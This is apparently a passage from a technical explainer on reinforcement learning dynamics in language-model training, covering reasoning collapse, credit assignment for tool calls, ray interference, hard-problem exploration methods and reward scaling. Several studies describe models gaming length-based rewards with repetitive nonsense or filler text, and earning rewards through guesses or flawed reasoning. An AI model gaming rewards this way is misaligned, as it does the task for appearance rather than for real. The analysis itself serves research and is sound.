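Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with Netflix data in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*. The models judged whether queries and responses met the company's guidelines, answering yes or no. The researchers scored these answers against human judgments using macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that weights the yes and no classes equally. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

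After about 70 training steps, Qwen stopped reasoning at length and its responses became much shorter. On the task of flagging sensitive queries, their average length fell from about 300 tokens to about 170, and the model's score fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Before training, Qwen had scored 0.748 without any reasoning, so training had removed almost all the benefit of reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this *reasoning collapse*. Two variants of GRPO that change how it weights or normalizes updates barely helped, scoring 0.758 and 0.762.

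Their explanation is that direct answers improved faster during training than reasoned ones, so the policy shifted toward them. The choice-and-skill model only partly fits these results. Reasoning scored higher at the start, so the model would predict that training makes it more common. Differences in how fast the two strategies improve could reverse that prediction, but they don't explain why the final score was below the starting score. The collapse was also not universal, since Mistral improved with training on all four tasks and Qwen improved on one.

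Dong and colleagues tried three ways of paying the model to keep reasoning:

- A bonus for every extra token made the model produce repetitive nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and its score fell to 0.210.
- A penalty for falling short of a target length brought responses to about 990 tokens. The model filled the space with coherent but useless text before guessing, and scored 0.760.
- A length bonus that the model received only for correct answers shorter than the target gave about 980 tokens and a score of 0.851.

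The successful version rewards a correct reasoned answer more than a correct guess, which in effect raises R relative to c. The first two rewarded length whether or not the answer was right, so the model could get the extra reward without learning to reason better. The conditional bonus also worked on a task where reasoning hadn't helped before training. GRPO alone had lowered the score on that task from 0.539 to 0.519, and adding the bonus raised it to 0.572.

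### How response length distorts the choice

A similar collapse can come from the way the algorithm weights tokens. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between a short answer and long reasoning, using one control token at the start of each response. The model first learned to produce both kinds of response in a warm-up phase. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct short answer earned a reward of 1, a correct long answer earned slightly less, and a wrong answer earned −1.

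If the reward for a correct long answer is discounted to 1 − d, long reasoning has a higher average reward than short answers only when its accuracy is more than 2/(2 − d) times theirs. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, one of the warmed-up models scored 29% with long reasoning and 7% with short answers, so long reasoning had the higher average reward at any discount. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, it scored 84% and 80%, so long reasoning would have the higher average reward only at a discount below about 0.09.

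With standard GRPO, the model abandoned long reasoning for both hard and easy questions. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in a batch used it. Fang and colleagues trace this to GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each response. Because of this averaging, the control token, which selects short or long reasoning, has a weight of one divided by the response's length. On another mathematics test, short responses averaged about 1,000 tokens and long ones about 6,800, so the control token received about a seventh as much weight in a long response as in a short one. Responses that encouraged short answers therefore dominated the updates to the model's choice between short and long reasoning.

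Their fix leaves the rewards unchanged but gives the control token a fixed weight of 1/1,000, whatever the length of the response, and averages over the remaining tokens separately. With this change, the model at first reasoned at length more often, because that was more accurate, and then less often as its short answers improved. By the end, it reasoned at length on every AIME problem, about half of the problems in MATH-500 and 13% of those in GSM8K. The original model, which always reasoned at length, had an accuracy of 28% on AIME. The trained model reached 27% with less than half as many tokens. It also used fewer tokens on MATH-500, but its accuracy there fell from 86% to 82%.

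A much larger weight of 0.5 caused the opposite problem. The model's choice of which questions to answer with long reasoning settled too early, so training dropped short answers to those questions before the model had a chance to improve them.

### When failed attempts discredit tools

Many small models initially perform worse when they use tools. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 21.0% on six mathematics tests without tools, but 5.5% when prompted to run code. A model with 3 billion parameters dropped from 31.6% to 20.2%. Both models did better with tools after training, so they initially scored lower because they lacked skill in using them.

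The study examines MT-GRPO, a version of GRPO for tasks in which a model takes several turns and can call a tool in each. As in GRPO, the whole attempt gets a single advantage, based on the final answer. A tool call that ran successfully therefore gets a negative advantage if the model makes a mistake later. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model this way, its accuracy rose and then fell below that of a reference model without tools. It continued to call tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

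They prove that, within a group containing both correct and incorrect attempts, the total credit for tool calls is negative exactly when incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones. Suppose five correct attempts take two turns each, with 50 tool-call tokens per turn, and three incorrect attempts take four turns each, with 80. MT-GRPO averages rewards over turns, so each token in a correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.10 and each token in an incorrect one about −0.91. The correct attempts contain 500 tool-call tokens and the incorrect ones 960, so the total credit is about 548 − 876 = −328, even though most of the attempts succeeded.

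Failed calls make this worse, because models tend to try again after an error. Each retry adds tool tokens to an attempt that is likely to fail anyway, and even a successful retry gets a negative advantage if the final answer is wrong. Retries also make the attempt longer, and MT-GRPO gives longer attempts more weight. In 73.6% of training batches, this weighting changed the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

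The proposed fix, TACA, has three parts. If the average advantage of the tool tokens in a group is negative, TACA raises all of their advantages by the same amount until the average is zero, which preserves the differences between good and bad attempts. It also compares the average reward of attempts with and without tools on the same question, and uses the difference to adjust training on the tokens where the model chooses whether to use a tool. This difference directly estimates s·R − c. Finally, TACA stores tool calls from successful attempts and keeps training the model to reproduce them, so the model continues to practice tool use even when its current attempts rarely succeed.

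| Average over six mathematics tests | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without tools | 21.0% | 31.6% |
| Untrained, prompted to use tools | 5.5% | 20.2% |
| GRPO without tools | 28.3% | 36.4% |
| MT-GRPO with tools | 28.6% | 39.9% |
| TACA with tools | 33.2% | 43.5% |

For the smaller model, ordinary training with tools was barely better than training without them, and most of the benefit appeared only with the corrected credit. Removing any one of the three parts lowered its average by 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points. TACA also raised its success rate in a simulated online shop from 56.8% to 67.2%.

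The smaller model stopped calling tools when trained with ReTool, an earlier method for training models to use them. Its accuracy on the training problems rose while it answered more and more of them without tools. Under TACA, 87% of correct attempts used tools.

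## How progress on easy tasks blocks hard ones

In a neural network, the same weights contribute to everything the agent does, so an update that improves one skill can weaken another. The choice-and-skill model does not include this interference, since it assumes that practicing one strategy has no effect on how well the agent carries out another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that interference can slow progress on a hard task even when the agent never has to choose between it and an easy one.

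### Two tasks that share a parameter

Schaul and colleagues start from an objective that is a sum of terms, J = J₁ + J₂ + …, where each term might be the average reward on one task, in one room of a game or against one opponent. Their smallest example has two contexts and two actions. The agent sees the context and picks one action, which ends the episode. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in context 2, and the other choices earn nothing. J₁ and J₂ are therefore the agent's chances of choosing correctly in contexts 1 and 2.

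The policy has three parameters. θ₁ affects only context 1, θ₂ affects only context 2, and θ₃ is a general preference for action 1 that applies in both:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)  and  J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is the softmax for two options. Raising θ₃ helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2, as the gradients show:

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1)
∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two parts. If the cosine is negative, a small step along one part's gradient makes the other part worse. In this example the cosine is −1/2 for all parameter values. The agent could avoid the conflict by raising θ₁ and θ₂ and leaving θ₃ alone, but each part's gradient also has a θ₃ component.

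When training follows the sum of the two gradients in very small steps, the parts change at these rates:

dJ₁/dt = J₁(1 − J₁) × [2J₁(1 − J₁) − J₂(1 − J₂)]
dJ₂/dt = J₂(1 − J₂) × [2J₂(1 − J₂) − J₁(1 − J₁)]

In each bracket, the first term is the progress from the part's own gradient, and the second is the damage from the other part's gradient. The quantity J(1 − J) peaks at a success rate of 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%, so a half-learned task has the strongest effect on the shared parameter.

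Suppose the agent succeeds 5% of the time in context 1, the hard one, and 50% of the time in context 2. The first bracket is then 0.095 − 0.25 = −0.155, so training makes the agent worse in context 1. Under the equations, J₁ falls to about 2% while J₂ rises to about 96%, and J₁ begins to recover only after that.

### Saddle points and plateaus

The success rates in the two contexts both stop changing at four points. The point where both rates are 0 is unstable, and the point where both are 1 is the stable optimum. The other two, where the agent has fully learned one context and always fails in the other, are saddle points. Training can approach a saddle point from one direction and leave in another, but it moves very slowly nearby.

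This slow stretch appears as a plateau in the training curve. In the example above, total performance improves almost 90 times more slowly at the slowest point than at the start. Schaul and colleagues show that progress on such a plateau is slowest where J₁ + J₂ = 1, and that the rate of improvement there is 2J₁²(1 − J₁)². If J₁ is ten times smaller at that point, progress is about a hundred times slower.

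They call a region *winner-take-all* if one part improves there while the other stalls or gets worse. When both success rates are low, this happens whenever one is more than about twice the other, which is true for about 59% of possible starting directions. In their simulations, half of the runs that started with a total performance of 0.2 out of 2 hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. Runs were more likely to hit such a plateau when their two starting success rates were more unequal.

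The problem gets worse with more tasks. With eight contexts, most runs learned about three and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, earlier updates have already been lowering the agent's success on the last tasks. Second, improving on a late task disturbs the tasks already learned, and their gradients then partly undo the improvement.

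### Why supervised learning escapes

One of the two conditions for ray interference is negative interference between the parts, which here comes from the shared parameter θ₃. If each context has its own parameters, the winner-take-all regions disappear.

The second is that the agent learns from data it generates itself. The factor J in J(1 − J) appears because the agent learns about the correct action only when it chooses that action, which it rarely does in the hard context. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct action every time, so J(1 − J) becomes 1 − J. A task the agent always fails then produces the strongest learning signal instead of none.

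Under supervised learning, the interference between the two contexts is still −1/2, but the hard context now improves when the success rates are 5% and 50%. If one context is far ahead, the agent can temporarily get worse at it while the weaker one catches up. There are no saddle points or plateaus under supervised learning.

Choosing actions uniformly at random during training also removed the problem. Even with only 10% random actions, the agent still learns something about a context in which its own policy always fails. Random actions work well in a bandit with two actions, where a random choice is right half the time, but they help much less in a hard-exploration task.

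The exact results apply to this small bandit. Schaul and colleagues found similar dynamics when they replaced the three parameters with deeper and wider networks, and they suspect that some plateaus in Atari games have the same cause. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, the agent has to learn to collect pellets, avoid ghosts and sometimes eat them. But they note that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, perhaps because common engineering practices reduce the interference.

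### When the two tasks have different rewards

In the original example, both contexts pay a reward of 1. The following extension to unequal rewards is not in Schaul and colleagues' paper, but it uses the same gradients. If a correct choice earns w₁ in the hard context and w₂ in the easy one, the objective becomes w₁J₁ + w₂J₂, and

dJ₁/dt = J₁(1 − J₁) × [2w₁J₁(1 − J₁) − w₂J₂(1 − J₂)]

The agent therefore improves at the hard context only if

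2w₁J₁(1 − J₁) > w₂J₂(1 − J₂)

If the agent succeeds 5% of the time in the hard context and 50% of the time in the easy one, the hard context needs about 2.6 times the reward of the easy one. The table gives the required ratio w₁/w₂ for other success rates.

| Success in the hard context | Easy context at 50% | Easy context at 90% | Easy context at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
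| 1% | 12.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 45 | 5 |

The required ratio is roughly inversely proportional to the success rate in the hard context, as was the upper end of the range in the break-even condition. It also falls as the agent masters the easy context, so a designer can either raise the reward for the hard task or wait. The drawback of waiting is that the success rate in the hard context keeps falling.

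On average, showing the agent the hard context 2.6 times as often has the same effect as multiplying the reward for that context by 2.6. Under GRPO, only the change in frequency would work, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards, which cancels any change in their scale.

That division helps hard questions somewhat. With large groups, it replaces each J(1 − J) in the condition with its square root. If the success rate is 5% on the hard question and 50% on the easy one, the hard question then needs only about 1.15 times the weight of the easy one. If the hard question's rate is 0.1%, it needs about 8 times the weight instead of 125. With small groups, however, most groups contain no correct answer to such a hard question, so progress depends on rare successes.

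### Mixing easy and hard mathematics problems

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, looked for ray interference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. They call a problem hard for a model if its *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, is close to zero even for large k. They selected problems that the model failed on all 128 attempts, and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt because a model can fail a problem it knows how to solve if it runs out of tokens.

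GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, so these problems contribute nothing to training until an attempt succeeds. In a later evaluation, the untrained model succeeded in 0.57% of its attempts at the hard problems, and training only on 256 of these problems raised this rate to 13.6%.

Adding easier problems to the training set can reduce how well a model learns to solve hard ones. When Qu and colleagues added 256 problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time, its results on the hard problems improved faster at first, then leveled off below those of the model trained on hard problems alone. The final success rate on the hard problems was 8.2%, and it was 2.2% with about 1,000 easy problems in the mixture. Adding problems that the model solved 60% of the time also reduced the number of hard problems it learned to solve.

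Some of this drop could be dilution, since the hard problems make up a smaller share of a mixture. A smaller experiment by Qu and colleagues helps separate dilution from interference. They paired one hard problem with either a closely related easy problem or an unrelated one that the model solved about as often. Both easy problems took up the same share of training. With the unrelated problem, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The paper describes the related problem's effect inconsistently, as a slight speedup in one place and a slowdown in another, but it was clearly less harmful than the unrelated one. Dilution alone can't explain that difference. The experiment shows that interference can occur in a language model, but it involves too few problems to show how common interference is.

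### Three exploration methods that failed

Qu and colleagues also tried three standard ways to make a policy explore more:

- An *entropy bonus* pays the model for keeping its choice of next token random. The number of hard problems it could solve barely changed, while the randomness grew out of control early in training and the model never recovered.
- Looser clipping lets a single update raise the probability of a rare successful answer further. This also increased randomness without making more problems solvable. Qu and colleagues explain that one large step lowers the model's confidence in its usual tokens without teaching it the successful answer properly.
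- A pass@k objective rewards the model for having at least one success among k attempts. Larger values of k gave steadily worse results.

The pass@k objective fails because it gives no reward when no attempt succeeds. To keep the answers varied, it also shares some of the credit for a success with the incorrect attempts. This narrows the difference in credit between right and wrong answers when the model most needs to learn from it.

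### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) gives the model the beginning of a known solution to each hard problem. Qu and colleagues tried openings of several lengths from a human-written or other reference solution and kept the shortest one from which the model solved the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then had to study the partial solution and finish it.

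Training used equal numbers of hard problems with and without this help. The model received rewards only for answers it produced itself and never had to imitate the given text. In the corridor example, POPE is like starting some episodes partway to the prize, where the agent has a realistic chance of reaching it.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
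|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard + 256 easy, with POPE | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

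POPE helped most when the mixture included many easy problems. With 1,000 of them, it raised the success rate on the hard problems from 2.2% to 14.0%. In the same mixture, it made almost no difference on AIME, a competition whose problems are closer in difficulty to the easy set, but it helped more on HMMT, a harder competition. Someone who looked only at AIME would have thought adding 1,000 easy problems was a complete success, even though the model had lost most of its progress on the hard ones.

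Qu and colleagues suggest how practice with a partial solution helps the model solve the problem without one. The model first learns to finish the problem from a promising intermediate point. Because it often goes back over earlier steps while reasoning, it also learns to succeed from points closer to the beginning. It then only has to get near one of these points when it works without help.

The researchers tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the partial solution. The model then solved more problems when given a partial solution but fewer without one, as the explanation predicts.

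Fine-tuning a model to imitate the same solutions worked badly. After training on the full solutions, the model solved the hard problems in only 2.0% of attempts. Training on the opening sections followed by the model's own successful endings raised this to 5.1%. POPE still requires a known solution for each hard problem and a model that can follow and build on it. Qu and colleagues expect that POPE may not be enough for problems that require knowledge the model lacks.

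### Interference within an ordinary training set

POPE's hard problems are an extreme case. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among problems that a model already solves some of the time. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems.

Suppose training updates the model on answer y to problem x. For a small step size η, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

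η × K × A(x, y)

where A is the advantage of the first answer and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. When K is negative, rewarding a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to another less likely. When K is positive, penalizing a wrong answer can do the same.

Computing K directly for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of answers that the original model had written. As training went on, each update had a larger effect on problems outside its batch, and correct answers from the original model became less likely. The model's average accuracy (pass@1) rose, but it solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts (pass@k). Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger negative interference correlated with a larger drop in pass@128, but this doesn't establish that the interference caused the drop.

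The training raised accuracy on problems the original model was already likely to solve, and lowered accuracy on those it was unlikely to solve.

Qwen2.5-Math, for example, sometimes reasons in code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, so the model gradually stopped using code. It also favored ordinary language on the Minerva test, even though code had been more accurate there at the start.

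Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains the model on a problem only if the model's *greedy* answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, is wrong. This prevents problems that the model already solves reliably from dominating the updates. SELF also penalizes the model for assigning low probability to answers that the original model would have given.

On Minerva, ordinary GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. SELF raised pass@1 to 30.4% and pass@256 to 71.7%. On the other tests, SELF's average accuracy was usually slightly lower than GRPO's, and on AIME 2024 the Llama model trained with SELF still solved fewer problems with many attempts than it had before training. Because SELF combines problem selection with a penalty for forgetting, these scores don't show how much each contributes. SELF also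 doesn't help a model find its first correct solution, so it couldn't replace POPE on problems where every attempt fails.

### Giving harder contexts more weight

Another approach keeps all the problems and changes the update. In a context where the agent succeeds with probability p, the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Supervised learning follows the gradient of log p, so the expected policy gradient is the supervised update multiplied by the agent's success rate. That success rate is the extra factor J in Schaul and colleagues' equations.

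Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, partly corrects for it by multiplying each term in the update by a gate:

gate = σ(advantage × surprisal)

An action's *surprisal* is the negative log of its probability, so rarer actions have higher surprisal. For an action with a probability of 1%, the gate is about 0.99 if the advantage is +1 and about 0.01 if it is −1. For an action with a probability of 90%, the gate is close to 1/2 either way. The agent therefore keeps almost all of the update from a rare success and largely ignores a rare failure, which it was already unlikely to repeat.

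If correct actions earn a reward of 1 and the method subtracts no average, the gate changes the weight of a context with success rate p from p to p / (1 + p). A context with 50% success then has 7 times the weight of one with 5% success, instead of 10 times. The gate for a success is always between 1/2 and 1, so in this setting it can at most halve the imbalance.

Even so, Osband found clear improvements. In one experiment, an agent guessed the digit in an image and was told only whether its guess was right. The gated method closed about half of the gap in error between an ordinary policy gradient and supervised training. It also beat an ordinary policy gradient that followed the exact expected direction, so its advantage didn't come only from reducing random noise.

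In another experiment, a small language model had to reverse a sequence of symbols. As the sequences and the set of symbols grew, the performance of other methods dropped sharply past a certain difficulty, while that of the gated method declined more gradually. On 28 simulated control tasks with three runs each, the gated method was never the worst. Osband does not establish how well it works with sparse rewards or in large language models.

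### Hard problems that stay unlearned

These remedies work only if a model learns a hard problem once it receives enough reward for correct attempts. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems that models fail to learn even then. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker scores the model's final answer.

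Researchers trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and studied the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct attempt during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the role of chance, they counted only problems that met this definition in all three training runs. Between 17% and 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable by this standard, about as many as the models consistently learned.

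Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the likely causes:

- They gave every problem exactly one correct and seven incorrect attempts per update, reusing earlier correct attempts where necessary. Unlearnable problems still lagged behind.
- Looser clipping and removing the penalty for drifting from the original model made no difference.
- They trained a model on unlearnable problems alone, with 64 attempts per problem. Its average reward barely rose.
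- They fine-tuned the smallest model on correct answers written by a larger one. It improved on the other problems but not on the unlearnable ones.

The last two results limit what ray interference can explain. Training only on unlearnable problems removes the competition from easy ones, and supervised fine-tuning removes the dependence on the model's own success rate. Under Schaul and colleagues' account, either change should have helped. Chen and colleagues also found little sign that updates from incorrect attempts were canceling those from correct ones.

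The unlearnable problems' gradients had little in common with those of other problems, so progress on those problems didn't carry over. This differs from ray interference, which requires gradients that point in opposing directions, so that progress on one problem undoes progress on another.

The correct attempts were also less useful than they looked. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning behind correct answers, and it gave much lower scores to reasoning on unlearnable problems. On one problem, which asked for the volume of a solid, the model being trained described the region as a square with some negative coordinates, multiplied the area by an unexplained factor of 1/8, and got the correct answer, 32. Rewarding this attempt reinforces reasoning that won't work on other problems.

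Practice on related problems didn't solve this either. GPT-5 wrote similar problems and broke the originals into smaller steps, which the model being trained learned easily, but it still couldn't solve the originals. Further general training before reinforcement learning looked more promising, since two Llama models had more similar gradients on hard problems after an additional 20 billion tokens of it. Chen and colleagues measured only the gradients in that comparison, not whether the models went on to learn the problems. All their experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and their 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

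Lucky answers can also damage what a model already knows. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training sets grouped by how often a model succeeded in eight attempts. Medium-difficulty problems helped most, and training on easy and medium problems without the hardest ones gave better results than training on the full dataset.

The study also trained models on one problem at a time. Training on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved performance on other problems. Hard problems had unpredictable effects. Some helped, but many left the model worse than before training. In one harmful case, the model earned its reward for a geometry problem by writing the correct number with no reasoning.

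This is a problem for any method that gives hard tasks more weight. Raising w₁ in the weighted equation helps if correct attempts come from a skill worth learning, but if they come from guesses or mistakes that cancel out, the higher reward teaches the model to guess. In POPE, training on hard problems alone slightly improved the model's scores on both competitions, which suggests that training on hard tasks doesn't inevitably teach guessing.

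### Simple policies come first

Agents may also learn in stages because better policies are more complex. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied an idealized learner that spreads its belief over many possible policies and updates it as it sees more episodes. They proved that, after n episodes, the learner favors the region of policies with the lowest value of approximately

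n × G + λ × log n

G is the policy's average regret per episode. λ is the *local learning coefficient*, which measures the policy's complexity by how precisely the parameters must be set to produce it. A wide range of parameter values can produce a simple policy, so its λ is low.

The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple but poor policy can win early and a complex but better one wins later. If the better policy lowers regret by δG and raises complexity by δλ, the switch happens at roughly the n for which

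n / log n = δλ / δG

Suppose δλ is 10. The switch comes after about 650 episodes if the better policy gains 0.1 in average return, but after about 9,100 if it gains only 0.01. A larger reward for the hard strategy therefore makes the switch happen sooner, even without any interference between tasks.

Elliott and colleagues tested these predictions on a neural network trained with REINFORCE. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese in an open grid of 11 × 11 cells. In one set-up, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse learned in three stages:

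1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It moved consistently toward the top left, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Regret was roughly constant within each stage and dropped quickly between stages. Estimated complexity jumped at each drop, as the theory predicts. During the last stage, estimated complexity slowly declined although the mouse's behavior barely changed, so the network apparently learned a simpler way to represent the same policy.

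The theorem applies to the idealized learner, and nobody has yet worked out exactly how it relates to the gradient-based training used in practice. The experiment used only one small world, but the designer's choices there affected how much the agent could gain from leaving each stage. Placing the cheese at random more often increased the benefit of learning the last policy, and lowering the discount factor increased the incentive to abandon the first one by making shorter routes relatively more valuable.

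## Why the absolute size of rewards matters in practice

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. For example, the best policy is the same whether a coin is worth 1 and a prize 10, or a coin is worth 100 and a prize 1,000. But training algorithms contain quantities that don't grow with the rewards, such as the step size and the critic's initial estimates. An agent may therefore learn a task at one *reward scale*, the absolute size of all the rewards, and fail to learn it at another.

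### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every step's reward also leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, because it shifts every action's value by the same amount, b / (1 − γ). If an episode can end, the constant adds b(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) to its return, where n is the number of steps the episode lasts. Longer episodes therefore gain more than shorter ones when b is positive and lose more when b is negative.

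The table shows the effect in the corridor at γ = 0.99. Wandering means moving back and forth for ten steps without reaching the coin or the prize.

| Added to every step | Coin (1 step) | Prize (10 steps) | Wandering (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.43 | −9.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 9.14 | 0 |
| +1 | 2 | 18.70 | 9.56 |

Adding −1 to the reward at each step makes the coin the best choice because it ends the episode sooner. The best choice switches from the prize to the coin at about −0.95. With +1 added, the prize is still best, but wandering is worth almost five times as much as the coin. The problem disappears if all episodes have the same length, as in Deep Sea, or if the agent keeps receiving the constant after the episode ends.

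### Step size, gradient clipping and critic error

A policy-gradient update is proportional to the step size times the advantage, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, large step sizes often made the policy settle before it found the far goal. A designer who raises the rewards without lowering the step size risks the same result.

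Optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient, which cancels most of the effect of multiplying all rewards by a constant. They handle sudden changes in scale less well. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to convert binary numbers to integers. Most of the answers were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to remain stable when the large answers appeared, and the network then learned almost nothing between them. RMSProp gave very similar results. An agent that finds a large reward after thousands of small ones faces a similar jump in scale.

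Many implementations also clip gradients, shortening any gradient longer than a fixed cap. Suppose the cap is 0.5, a batch of episodes with only coins gives a gradient of length 0.2, and a batch with a prize gives one of length 2. After clipping, the prize batch has 2.5 times the effect of the coin batch instead of 10 times. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the lengths become 2 and 20, clipping reduces both to 0.5, and the two batches have the same effect.

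The critic also introduces errors. If its random initial estimates are off by about 0.1, they hide a reward of 0.01 but barely affect a reward of 10. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that large initial predictions could delay learning in DreamerV3, an agent that practices in a simulation it learns from experience. DreamerV3's critic therefore starts by predicting zero. Large rewards can still cause problems, because if all returns are large and positive, they all exceed the critic's initial prediction, and the first updates reinforce whatever the agent happened to do.

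### The balance with an entropy bonus

The *entropy* of a policy measures how random its choices are. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds τ × entropy to the objective, where the weight τ is usually fixed. In a task with a single decision, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus chooses action i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ). Multiplying the rewards by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing τ by ten.

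The table uses the earlier choice between idling, a low-effort action with a reward of 0.3 and a high-effort action with a reward of 1. It shows what happens at τ = 0.2 when all the rewards are ten times smaller or larger. The third column assumes that the agent knows the reward for the low-effort action but still values the high-effort action at zero because it has never succeeded at it.

| Costly reward | Cheap reward | Chance of trying the costly action before knowing its reward | Chance of choosing it afterwards |
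|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 32% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 15% | 96% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 3.3 million | over 99.99% |

The reward ratio is the same in all three rows. With small rewards, the agent explores a lot but never commits to the best action. With large rewards, it would commit if it found the best action, but it is unlikely to discover that the action that carries a penalty is better.

Even a well-chosen weight on an exploration bonus involves a compromise between avoiding local optima and keeping a high return. In *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) studied a car that starts on the floor of one valley and earns more if it crosses a hill to a deeper one. Without a bonus, the best policy had a return of 71.8, but training could get stuck at a local optimum with a return of 62.2. With an entropy bonus on actions weighted at 0.1, a local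 optimum remained. A weight of 0.5 removed it, but the policy that maximized the new objective had a return of only 64.1. Dividing the car's rewards by five while keeping the weight at 0.1 would have the same effect as raising the weight to 0.5.

A bonus for visiting varied positions worked better. At a weight of 0.1, it removed the local optimum and left the best policy's return at 71.7. But the agent has to estimate how often it visits each position, which is difficult in larger tasks.

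### Reward clipping and Pop-Art in Atari agents

Reward scale became a practical problem when researchers wanted the same training settings to work on many Atari games. The highest possible scores range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. In 2015, DQN handled this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. It also clipped the errors in its value estimates to the same range.

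Unlike rescaling, clipping changes the ratio between rewards. In the corridor, it would reduce the prize from 10 to 1 and leave the coin at 1, making the coin the better choice at any discount factor below 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but DQN received the same reward for a ghost as for a pellet. The agent therefore maximized the number of times it scored instead of its total points. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this objective happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

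Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art as an alternative. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns that the network has to predict, and trains the network on

(return − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same when converted back to the original scale. Without this adjustment, one unusually large return would disturb the predictions for every other state.

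*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* compared gradient sizes across 57 Atari games. Across 95% of the games, typical gradient sizes differed by a factor of more than a million with unclipped rewards, almost 10,000 with clipped rewards, and less than 100 with Pop-Art, which normalizes the learning targets. With neither clipping nor Pop-Art, no single step size could have suited all the games.

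With Pop-Art and unclipped rewards, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man* and scored higher than the agent trained on clipped rewards. It did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. In *Time Pilot*, however, it learned to shoot a valuable mothership quickly and move on to the next level, while the agent with clipped rewards shot at everything and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

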